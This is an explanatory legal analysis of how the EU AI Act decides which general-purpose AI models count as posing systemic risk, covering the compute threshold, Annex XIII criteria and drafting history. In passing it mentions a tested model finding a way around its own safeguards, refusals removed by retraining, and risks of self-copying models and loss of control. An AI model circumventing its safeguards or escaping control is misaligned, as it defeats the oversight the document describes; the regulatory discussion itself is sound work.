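# General Benchmarks or Dangerous Capabilities: What the EU AI Act Compares When It Classifies a Model as a Systemic Risk

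## What does the EU AI Act compare when it looks for systemic risk?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The rules for a system depend on its use. Chapter V instead covers the models underlying those products, however they are later used. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces Chapter V through its AI Office.

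Every provider of a general-purpose AI model (broadly, whoever develops one and places it on the EU market under its own name) must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source releases are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models "with systemic risk", a smaller group, have considerably more duties. Whether a model belongs to that group depends on a comparison with the most advanced models of the day, but no article of the Act specifies which abilities to compare.

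### The definitions

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that other companies can integrate into many products. Large language models are the usual example. This definition gives developers little to check, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step on a computer, and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold, but the Commission treats it as out of scope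 if transcription is all it does well. A narrow model can therefore stay outside Chapter V even if its one skill could do great harm.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison. They must "match or exceed" those "recorded" in the "most advanced" general-purpose AI models. The definition contains no score, list of skills or named model. The standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that matches them one year can be well behind two years later without having changed. The European Commission accepts this consequence and does not take the phrase to mean a fixed level of capabilities. In an earlier set of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in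 the AI Act*, it added that the group of covered models may change with the state of the art and with society's adaptation to more capable models.

Under Article 3(65), a risk counts as systemic only if it is "specific to" the high-impact capabilities that some general-purpose AI models have. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the model's developer to the people who use products built on it.

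The Act's examples of systemic risk are in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, which guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 110 lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and problems of control. It also lists harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy.

Under the Act, systemic risk depends on high-impact capabilities, which are defined by comparison with other models. The definition of high-impact capabilities refers only to "capabilities" without specifying a kind, though lawyers can argue over whether the wording of the definitions and recitals favours one kind over another.

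### Three routes to classification

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model is classified as a systemic risk if suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. The article names no particular benchmark. Classification on this route needs no decision by the Commission. The provider's duties begin when the model meets the condition, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks.

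Few developers could say with confidence when their model matched the world's best, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This threshold remains in the text as amended to 27 July 2026. The total includes pre-training (the long initial run on a large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A provider may try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, but its duties apply while the Commission considers its arguments.

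The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. It must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users and the tools the model can operate. Under *Article 52*, a provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and only for reasons that have arisen since.

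The compute presumption, set at 10^25 FLOP, matters most in practice. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes roughly 53,000 chip-weeks, or about a thousand chips running for a year. Real training runs need more because chips don't run at full speed throughout. In its questions and answers, the Commission put the cost of a training run at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros.

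Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Developers can also calculate compute easily before training a model, whereas benchmarks require a trained model. Outsiders such as cloud companies can verify the figure, and a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. *Recital 111* similarly describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks.

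Heim and Koessler concede that a compute threshold has equally clear weaknesses. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By the estimates they cite, work after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Some models trained with little compute may be dangerous, and some trained with a great deal may not be. They conclude that crossing the threshold should trigger scrutiny, and that tests of the model should determine which safeguards it needs.

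Training compute also does not show what a model is good at. If two developers each use more than 10^25 FLOP, one to train a model strong in law and literature and the other to train a model strong in software and network security, the presumption treats both models alike. The Commission can therefore sort models by compute without deciding which abilities to compare, but it has to make that decision when a provider disputes the presumption or a capable model falls below the threshold.

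### What follows for the provider

*Article 55* adds four duties to those that bind every provider of a general-purpose AI model:

- The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
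- It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risk throughout a model's life, which it interprets as beginning with the large pre-training run. Releasing a model as open source does not exempt its provider. To show that they comply, providers may rely on the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU code from July 2025. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

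These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

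The Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), associates these duties with fairly specific harms: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. A provider must look for such dangers once its model is classified as a systemic risk. Whether the same dangers help determine that classification is a separate question.

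### Two families of tests

Developers and outside testers measure models in two broad ways, and either could supply the "indicators and benchmarks" of Article 51.

General capability benchmarks are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions in fourteen areas, including law, economics and engineering, most with ten possible answers. GPQA Diamond is a smaller and harder set written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. A typical chemistry question describes a sequence of reactions and asks which of four structures is the final product. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, which can be compared with other models' scores.

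Dangerous-capability tests measure abilities that could directly enable large-scale harm. Some are exams. In a virology question set, for example, the model may have to say what an experimenter should change after a laboratory experiment has gone wrong, which takes practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. Others are more like exercises, such as a simulated network attack. Testers build an isolated copy of a company's computer network, give the model access to one machine, and record how many of the steps towards a protected database it completes without help.

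General benchmarks and tests for dangerous capabilities overlap. Heim and Koessler point out that many capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves harmless and harmful ends. A model that is good at finding software faults, for example, can find them for the owner or for an intruder. How closely scores on the two kinds of test follow each other is an important empirical question.

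### Capability and propensity

Both kinds of test are meant to measure capability, which is what a model is able to do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do when asked or left alone. Suppose a model refuses every request to attack a network, but completes most of the attack after a tester rewords the request or briefly retrains the model to remove the refusals. The model had the capability all along, and only its propensity changed. A model can also readily ignore its instructions but be too weak to do much damage.

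The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do affects measurement, because a model that refuses to answer scores badly on a dangerous-capability test and can look less able than it is. It also matters legally. Article 3(64) concerns only capabilities, and the Commission holds that a provider cannot avoid classification by pointing to safeguards. Propensity matters elsewhere in the Act, since the "unintended issues of control" in Recital 110 concern both what a model does and what it can do.

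### Models A and B

Suppose two general-purpose AI models, A and B, were each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, so the compute presumption applies to neither. Suppose also that the most advanced models answer 95% of GPQA Diamond correctly and complete all 30 steps of a simulated network attack. Model A answers 94% of the questions correctly and does about as well on other general tests, but completes only 6 steps of the attack. Model B answers 70% of the questions correctly and completes all 30 steps.

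Whether A or B has capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models depends on the comparison basis, the set of capabilities used to compare a model with the leaders. Only A qualifies on general benchmarks, and only B qualifies on the network attack. If matching the leaders on either basis is enough, both models qualify, but if a model must match them on both, neither does.

The choice determines what each provider has to do. If the EU compared general capabilities, the developer of B, the model that can break into the company's network, would have to produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but would not have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designated the model. If the EU compared dangerous capabilities, the same would apply to the developer of A, whose model equals the best in the world at nearly everything else.

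## Which capabilities do the Act's definitions and recitals mean?

EU lawyers interpret a provision by its wording, its context and the purpose of the law, with the drafting history as a secondary aid. Recitals are part of the context. A court can use a recital to choose between two possible meanings of an article, but not to override the article.

A competent lawyer could defend three readings of "high-impact capabilities." On the broad reading, the Act compares models' general ability, because the definition does not mention any hazard. On the hazard reading, it compares abilities that could enable large-scale harm, because the Act regulates risk and Recital 110 gives examples of the risks its drafters had in mind. On the two-step reading, a model must match the most advanced models and, separately, pose a systemic risk.

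### The wording of Article 3(64)

A model can "match or exceed" the leaders by equalling them, and the Act does not say how close it must come to count as a match. Model A in the earlier example answers 94% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, and the leaders answer 95%. The test has 198 questions, so the gap is about two questions, and a model's score can change by that much from one run to the next. Whether A "matches" the leaders depends on how much measurement error the Commission or a court will ignore.

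The plural "capabilities" is harder to interpret. If a model had to match the best of the leading models on every capability, few models, and perhaps none, would qualify, since one leader may be best at mathematics and another at coding. If matching them on a single capability were enough, a small model that summarised news articles as well as they do would qualify. The legislature can hardly have intended either result, so the definition must require some kind of overall judgement. That means deciding how much weight to give each capability, such as answering law exam questions or carrying out steps in a network attack, and Article 3(64) contains no guidance on this.

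The word "recorded" means that a model is compared with what testers have found in the leading models, rather than with what those models could in principle do. In practice this favours general benchmarks, because developers publish general scores with nearly every release but often disclose the results of weapons or cyber tests only in part. But a recorded result need not be public, and the AI Office has powers to obtain unpublished information. The record can also grow after release because, according to Recital 111, the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market.

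"Most advanced" describes the models, not any one ability. The Commission needs some idea of which models lead before it can compare anything, and people who call a model advanced usually mean that it is good at many things. This is the best evidence in the definition itself for the broad reading, but it is weaker when several developers are close together. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) point out in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that if progress levels off, it becomes unclear which models count as the most advanced.

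The advanced models that set the threshold must also be general-purpose. A specialised program that outperforms every chatbot at designing proteins does not raise the threshold. Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A lawyer could therefore argue that a company's unreleased model does not raise the threshold either, however capable it is.

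All official language versions of the Act are equally authentic, so differences between them could matter. The French version refers to capabilities "égales ou supérieures" (equal or superior) to those "enregistrées" (recorded) in the most advanced models. The German version uses "festgestellten" (established or found). This is slightly wider than "recorded" and would more easily cover an expert's finding that does not come from a standard test. Both versions refer to capabilities in the plural and neither mentions a hazard, so they confirm the English wording without narrowing it.

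Only the label "high-impact" hints at consequences. The definition does not use the word "impact", and it replaces the label's ordinary meaning, which would suggest capabilities that can do a lot of damage or at least change a lot.

### The circle between the two definitions

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so identifying systemic risks requires knowing which capabilities are high-impact. Article 3(64) defines those capabilities by reference to the most advanced models and does not mention risk. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from the AI-Regulation Chair in Grenoble written soon after the political deal of December 2023, called the definitions "tautologically structured".

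The chain of definitions ends with the leading models and their test results. It becomes circular only if the lawyer uses Article 3(65) to interpret Article 3(64), because the risks and the capabilities would then be identified by reference to each other. The hazard reading comes close to doing this.

The phrase "specific to" is also a problem, because if it meant exclusive to frontier models, Article 3(65) would have covered very little in 2023. The Grenoble analysis reviewed the system card in which OpenAI described GPT-4's risks that year. The card covered false statements, bias, disinformation, weapons proliferation, cybersecurity and several other risks, but developers had already seen most of them in smaller models. The analysis found one newly observed risk, which arose when testers connected GPT-4 to other systems and the model found a way around its own safeguards.

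Hacker and colleagues set out three possible meanings:

- The kind of risk, such as support for cyberattacks, must exist only in the most advanced models. This would exclude most known risks, because older models pose them too.
- The level of risk must be significantly higher in the most advanced models. Help with weapons would count once leading models gave attackers much more assistance than older ones did.
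- The risk must stem from some capability that the most advanced models have, such as producing text, even if weaker models have it as well. Large-scale discrimination and false statements could then count.

They conclude that the law requires a higher level of risk, although they would have preferred a more open definition. The Act elsewhere defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which is a matter of degree, and Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with capability. They reject the loosest meaning because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and very large amounts of compute, which would make little sense if the drafters had meant ordinary text generation. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice's list of risks support the same reading.

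If they are right, identifying a systemic risk requires measuring how much more dangerous the leading models are than older ones, which a score on a science exam doesn't show. Article 3(65) therefore brings hazard into the scheme even though Article 3(64) does not, and the dispute between the readings is largely about when in the procedure hazard becomes relevant.

### Recitals 110 and 111

The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating draft of 6 December, contains a nearly finished version of Recital 110. The recital first lists broad effects: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to public health, democratic processes or economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. According to the draft, systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and also depend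 on factors such as its reliability, its autonomy, the tools it can use and how easily someone can remove its guardrails.

The recital then lists the more familiar dangers that "international approaches" had "so far" identified: weapons, cyberattack, control of physical systems, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, disinformation, and a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

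Recital 110 helps the hazard reading but also creates problems for it. It gives examples of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines, but does not explain high-impact capabilities. Its list of risks is not exhaustive, so a test limited to the named dangers would miss others that emerge later. The list also covers more than the usual dangerous-capability tests, including bias and disinformation. These can do great harm through a model with ordinary language skills and a very large number of users, which a simulated network attack would not detect. A lawyer who derives the comparison basis from Recital 110 has to explain why weapons and cyberattacks count but bias does not, and the recital gives no reason for the distinction.

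Recital 111, which directly addresses classification, states in the full text published by the European Commission that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities" and that a model should count as presenting them if it has high-impact capabilities. The key sentence for the choice of tests states that thresholds, tools and benchmarks "should be strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk".

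The recital joins the three items with "and". A broad exam such as MMLU-Pro plausibly predicts generality, but it may or may not predict systemic risk. A simulated network attack is much closer to a listed risk, but it is a doubtful predictor of generality, since a developer could train a model heavily on security work and neglect the rest. If the recital is read literally, neither type of test satisfies it alone unless the two produce closely related scores. The word "associated" suggests that the drafters assumed they would, or at least that risk rises with general capability. If that assumption is right, it hardly matters which type of test is used to compare models; otherwise, the recital supports a mixture of tests better than it supports either type alone.

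Other parts of Recital 111 lean towards the broad reading. The recital describes compute as an approximation "for model capabilities" and the additional benchmarks as "for model capability", with no adjective before "capabilities" or "capability" to narrow the kind meant. It also allows tests to take account of how a provider will release a model and how many users it may affect, but those factors concern reach and don't favour weapons or cyber tests over general ones.

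### From "very capable" to "high-impact"

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special tier for the most capable models. Parliament, the Council and the Commission added that tier in the last three months of 2023, during the trilogues, the negotiations in which they agree on a final text.

The first version is in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October to the member states' representatives. It proposed extra duties for "very capable foundation models", meaning those whose capabilities went beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". "Foundation model" was the term then used for what became general-purpose AI models. The Spanish presidency of the Council justified the extra duties by possible systemic risk, such as risk to life or public health, or massive disinformation.

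The October note treated compute as a stand-in for such capabilities because no tools yet existed to predict or measure them. The presidency proposed a compute threshold matched to the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, and later legal acts would set out proper measurement methods. A provider whose model was above the threshold could argue that the model was not "very capable". The future AI Office could include a model below the threshold, particularly if scientists raised concerns about it.

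The negotiators did not settle on this text. By the end of October they had the label "high impact", but Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) reported after that month's trilogue that the criteria for applying it still had to be defined. In mid-November, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, France and Germany were among several governments that opposed a stricter tier for models and wanted the law to focus on the risk of AI systems instead.

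A second note, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) of 28 November, has the definition of high-impact capabilities in its final wording. A model now has only to match the most advanced models, whereas the October text required it to go beyond the state of the art. The note also defines a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" as a model with high-impact capabilities whose outputs "may not be known and understood" when its developer releases it, and which "may therefore" raise systemic risks. The December draft does not include this definition.

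Under the November text, a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU would have qualified whatever its capabilities. The Commission's draft of 6 December removed that route and lowered the compute threshold. Recital 111 as adopted still treats significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, which looks like a remnant of the deleted route. The December draft defined systemic risk as requiring both a significant market impact due to reach "and" negative effects on health, safety or society. The adopted Article 3(65) has "or" instead, so a risk can qualify through its harmful effects without wide reach. This slightly supports the hazard reading, since a model that few people use could still pose a systemic risk by enabling a biological attack.

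| Text | Test for the upper tier | Compute threshold | What a provider could contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023 | Capabilities beyond the state of the art, perhaps not fully understood | Based on the best models expected in 2024/25 | That the model is "very capable" |
| 28 November 2023 | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or wide reach | 10^26 FLOP | That the model presents systemic risks |
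| 6 December 2023 | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | 10^25 FLOP | That the model presents systemic risks |
| Adopted Act | Same as 6 December | 10^25 FLOP | That the model presents systemic risks |

In all four texts the Commission or AI Office could also include a model by decision.

Agence Europe reported that negotiators agreed on the rules for foundation models within the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy to replace them with codes of conduct. The Council's press release on the deal, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), described high-impact models as having "capabilities, and performance well above the average". That standard is much lower than matching the best models, and a press summary has little legal weight.

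The negotiating papers modestly support the broad reading. In October and November the presidency was concerned that models at or beyond the frontier might have abilities nobody yet understood. A regulator with that concern cannot limit the comparison to a list of known dangers. But these papers show what the presidency or the Commission proposed, not what Parliament believed it was accepting. A court would use them to confirm a meaning it had reached by other means.

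### The case for broad ability

The simplest argument is for the broad reading. The legislature defined the term without mentioning any hazard, and a court should not add one. The compute presumption fits this reading, since training compute is a rough measure of general ability. The reading also has a policy rationale. Heim and Koessler argue that people can be expected to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so the stakes are higher when one fails or produces biased output. On this view, general ability is itself a source of large-scale risk, and testing only whether a model helps with weapons would miss much of that risk.

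Article 3(64) doesn't mention hazards, but it doesn't exclude them either. If the leading models can complete a 30-step network attack and somebody has recorded it, that ability is among "the capabilities recorded" in them. A comparison limited to knowledge, reasoning and coding exams would leave out part of what the definition covers and miss Model B, which completes the attack. The broad reading therefore justifies a wide set of tests that includes dangerous capabilities, rather than general benchmarks alone, but it leaves open how much weight those capabilities should get.

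### The case for dangerous capabilities

The hazard reading relies on the Act's purpose. Using test scores in law and economics to decide which models have duties under Article 55 would be a strange way to find those most likely to help with an attack. The label "high-impact" and Recital 110 both suggest that the drafters cared about consequences.

Article 51(1) also supports this argument because it calls for evaluation with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". Whether a tool is appropriate depends on its purpose, which here is to identify models with systemic risk. Recital 111 also supports it by requiring tests that predict that risk.

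However, the reading goes too far as an interpretation of Article 3(64). It adds the word "dangerous" to a definition that covers all capabilities, based on a recital that explains a different definition. It also makes the two definitions circular. People were already proposing hazard-based wording at the time. RCG, a science-policy organisation, published a position paper for the trilogue that defined a frontier model partly by "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The Grenoble analysis noted that researchers had used similar language in July 2023, when they suggested 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", and it found no clear answer on whether high-impact capabilities meant the same thing. The adopted definition contains no such phrase. This is weak evidence against the reading, because an outside organisation's proposal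 does not prove that negotiators considered and rejected it, but the proposals show that a hazard-based definition was easy to write.

The argument from "appropriate" holds despite these objections, because it concerns only how the Commission measures capabilities and does not narrow the definition. The Commission could accept that every capability counts in principle and still give a large weight to tests of network attacks or laboratory troubleshooting because it judges that they better predict systemic risk. A provider would find it difficult to argue that this choice contradicts the text.

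### The case for two steps

Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. They acknowledge that Article 51(1) seems at first glance to make them sufficient, but object that any model among the most advanced would then qualify, even if it could do no systemic harm, for example because it had near-perfect guardrails. In their view, the model must also pose a risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65), which requires the risk to be significant, specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread at scale along the value chain.

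The wording of Article 51(1) is hard to reconcile with this. A model "shall be classified" as one with systemic risk "if it meets any of the following conditions", one of which is having high-impact capabilities. "Shall" leaves no discretion, and "any" means that one condition is enough. Recital 111 confirms this reading, since a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". Under the recital, meeting the compute threshold creates a presumption of systemic risk, whereas under Article 51(2) it creates only a presumption of high-impact capabilities. The drafters apparently saw no gap between having high-impact capabilities and presenting systemic risk.

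The Act's procedure also makes it difficult to argue that classification requires proof of systemic risk. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission starts when the model meets the capability condition, even if no risk has been proven. Article 55 then requires the provider to assess systemic risks. If proof were required first, the provider would have to complete much of that assessment before it had any duty to carry it out. The guardrails example gives the argument little support, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to avoid classification.

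The rebuttal procedure in Article 52(2) is the best support for a second step. The November and December drafts already contained the provisions that became Article 52(2), which allowed a provider to show that "exceptionally", although its model met the requirement, it did not present systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". In October the presidency had proposed that providers could contest only whether a model was "very capable". The change from capability to risk means that the Act treats the two as separable. A provider whose model is as capable as the leading models can avoid classification by proving that it does not present a systemic risk.

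A weaker version of the two-step reading fits the whole text. High-impact capabilities are enough for classification unless the provider proves, in an exceptional case, that its model poses no systemic risk. Under the stronger version, either the provider could decide for itself that its model posed no systemic risk and never notify the Commission, or the Commission would have to demonstrate a risk before any duties began. The difference matters most when a provider is slow to cooperate.

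Under the weaker version, Model A's provider notifies the Commission and has to comply with its duties while the Commission considers its arguments. The provider could point out that the model completed only 6 of 30 steps in the network attack, but it would also need to address weapons, loss of control and the other risks in Recital 110, so one poor cyber score would not help much. Neither version changes the outcome for Model B, because a second step can only remove models that passed the first. If the first step compares general ability, B fails it, and only a Commission decision can classify it as a model with systemic risk.

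Hacker and colleagues offer the two-step reading as an account of the current law, but they are unhappy with this outcome. They argue that less advanced models can also cause systemic harm, citing older image models that people have used to make fake sexual images of real women. They also object that a model can lose its classification when better ones appear, although its risks have not changed. They propose that the legislature define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and state separately which models have to meet the extra duties.

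### The 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, makes more than forty amendments to the Act but leaves Articles 3(64), 3(65), 51 and 52 unchanged, along with Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation. In Article 3, it replaces the definition of "safety component" and adds definitions of small and mid-sized companies. That Parliament and the Council kept the other provisions does little to help choose between the readings, since the amendments mainly aimed to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems and simplify paperwork.

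The Omnibus restates the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts under Article 51(3). Under that article the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, whereas the December 2023 draft only empowered it to do so. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Parliament and the Council each have three months to block a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three.

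A delegated act under Article 51(3) could name the tests that count as evidence of high-impact capabilities, and so decide in practice which capabilities are compared. It could not change the definition in Article 3(64), because that provision covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators. A provider could still ask the Court of Justice whether the chosen tests measured what the definition covers.

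## What do the Annex XIII criteria measure?

*Annex XIII* of the Act lists seven criteria, (a) to (g), for the Commission to consider, but only when it designates a model by its own decision. A provider assessing whether its own model has high-impact capabilities does not have to use them, although it would be odd if the Commission counted something in one procedure and ignored it in the other.

The Commission "shall take into account" all seven criteria. The annex doesn't weight them, and only one includes a numerical threshold. According to Recital 111, the Commission should decide on the basis of an "overall assessment", so a model can do poorly on several criteria and still be classified as a systemic risk.

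| Criterion | What it covers | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Broad ability, indirectly |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Broad ability, indirectly |
| (c) | Training compute, or estimates of cost, time or energy | Broad ability, indirectly |
| (d) | Types of input and output, with thresholds for each | Broad ability within each type; possibly a dangerous capability if the model handles biological sequences |
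| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including number of tasks, adaptability, autonomy, scalability and tools | Broad ability; autonomy and tools also bear on dangerous capabilities |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market due to reach, with a presumption at 10,000 registered business users | Reach |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Reach |

The annex does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, although Recital 110 lists both among the systemic risks. Only points (d) and (e) come close to addressing hazards, each in a few words at the end of a longer criterion.

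### Size and training effort

Points (a) to (c) concern how the developer built the model. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Developers count training data in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models with more parameters, data and compute have tended to do better on a wide range of tests, so these figures are rough evidence of broad ability, but they are not evidence that a model can break into a network.

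The parameter count is probably the weakest of the criteria, because a small model trained on a larger model's answers may outperform older models many times its size. The "quality" of the data in point (b) could in principle be relevant to hazard, since a data set full of laboratory protocols for growing viruses is evidence of what the model may have learned. But its only example of a measure is the number of tokens, which suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of volume.

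Point (c) uses the same quantity as the compute presumption, but also allows the Commission to estimate compute from the cost of training, the time it took or the energy it consumed. This helps when a provider gives no figure or the Commission doubts the one it gives. For example, Heim and Koessler put the A100 chip at about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week, so a developer that ran a thousand of these chips for 35 weeks cannot have used more than about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-thirds of the threshold.

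The presumption already applies above 10^25 FLOP, so point (c) matters mostly for models somewhat below the threshold. It would not distinguish between models A and B, each trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Input and output types

A modality is a type of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images or sound. Under point (d), the Commission considers a model's modalities and "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The annex therefore provides for comparing an image generator with the best image generators, even if it cannot answer any questions in GPQA Diamond. A basis for this comparison is hard to find in Article 3(64), which refers to the most advanced general-purpose models as one group. The Act contains no thresholds for individual modalities, so the Commission would have to set them or work them out for each case.

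The criterion ends with the "specific type of inputs and outputs", and the annex gives biological sequences as its example. These are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A model that can read and write them might help a chemist design an enzyme or someone else alter a virus. Of the annex's examples, this one is the closest to a recognised route to mass harm.

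Even so, the example identifies a kind of data and does not measure how well a model handles it. A chatbot that accepts a protein sequence and returns nonsense would fit the description as well as one that designs working proteins. The Commission would still need laboratory or computer tests to tell them apart, and those tests come under point (e). The example may also matter less than it seems, because Chapter V covers only general-purpose models, and a specialised model such as ESM3, which generates proteins, may fall outside it. The example is easiest to apply to a large general model whose developer has also trained it on biological data.

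Biological sequences are only an example, so the Commission could treat other data types in the same way. Chemical structures are an obvious candidate. Software code is a harder case, because nearly all leading language models write code and most people who use them for coding have harmless purposes.

### Tests, autonomy and tools

Point (e) is the only criterion that directly concerns test results. It covers "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model" and lists factors to consider. The number of tasks a model can do without additional training and its ability to learn new ones measure generality. Its level of autonomy, scalability and access to tools concern how far it can act on its own and what it can act on.

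Access to tools affects hazard because it changes what a careless or malicious user can do with a model, even though it does not change the model's knowledge. Suppose a model can describe every step of the simulated network attack. If it can only produce text, a person has to type each command, report the result and ask for the next step. If it can run commands itself, it can work through the attack without help. Autonomy matters for a similar reason, because a model that loses track after five steps needs a skilled person to keep it going.

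These factors still do not measure a dangerous capability. An autonomous model with a web browser may book train tickets or look for unprotected servers, and point (e) does not distinguish between the two. "Scalability" is even vaguer. It might mean that a user can run thousands of copies at once, which would matter a great deal in a cyberattack, or only that the model improves when its developer adds compute.

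The annex also doesn't make clear whose tools count. A developer may sell access to a text model without tools, while another company connects the same model to a command line. The annex refers to the tools the model "has access to", which could mean the tools its provider supplies or any that customers have attached. The wider meaning fits a law concerned with risks that spread along the value chain, but it would make the classification of one provider's model depend on other companies' products.

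Despite these gaps, point (e) gives the Commission its clearest basis for using tests of dangerous capabilities. "Evaluations of capabilities" is broad enough to cover a virology exam or a simulated attack, and nothing in the annex restricts the phrase to general benchmarks. The factors listed after it leave out weapons and cyberattack, but the word "including" introduces them, so a provider would have only a weak argument that the omission excludes such tests. Point (e) does not oblige the Commission to run them, however, and a designation based entirely on exam scores in mathematics and law would also satisfy it.

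The criterion covers what a model can do. The annex does not mention a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is a propensity rather than a capability. It also omits a model's reliability and how easily its guardrails can be removed, both of which Recital 110 treats as influencing risk.

### Reach

Under point (f), the Commission considers whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. In the negotiating text of November 2023, reaching that number was enough to put a model in the upper tier, but it now satisfies only one of seven criteria. Point (g) covers the number of registered end-users and sets no threshold.

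The 10,000 threshold refers to registered business users, so a bank that builds a customer assistant on a model counts as one business user even if a million people talk to the assistant. The presumption would still apply if thousands of the registered firms hardly used the model, because it depends on availability. It fits badly with models that anyone can download without registering.

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, published six studies by outside experts, including *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* by Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025). They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which excludes people who only read an article it wrote. Their main concern is bias. A chatbot that always argues against regulating AI, for example, may sway each user only slightly, but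 across millions of users it could distort public debate, even if the model is not near the frontier. They accept that such harm is probably less severe than a catastrophe caused by a highly capable model, but consider it almost certain to be occurring already. They propose that companies hosting models report each model's monthly user numbers, counting only people who send more than a set number of requests. The authority would add up the figures across hosts and treat reach as relevant perhaps only once a model had millions of users. The researchers reject surveys because most people do not know which version of a model they are using, and they leave open whether the Act allows the EU to demand the reports.

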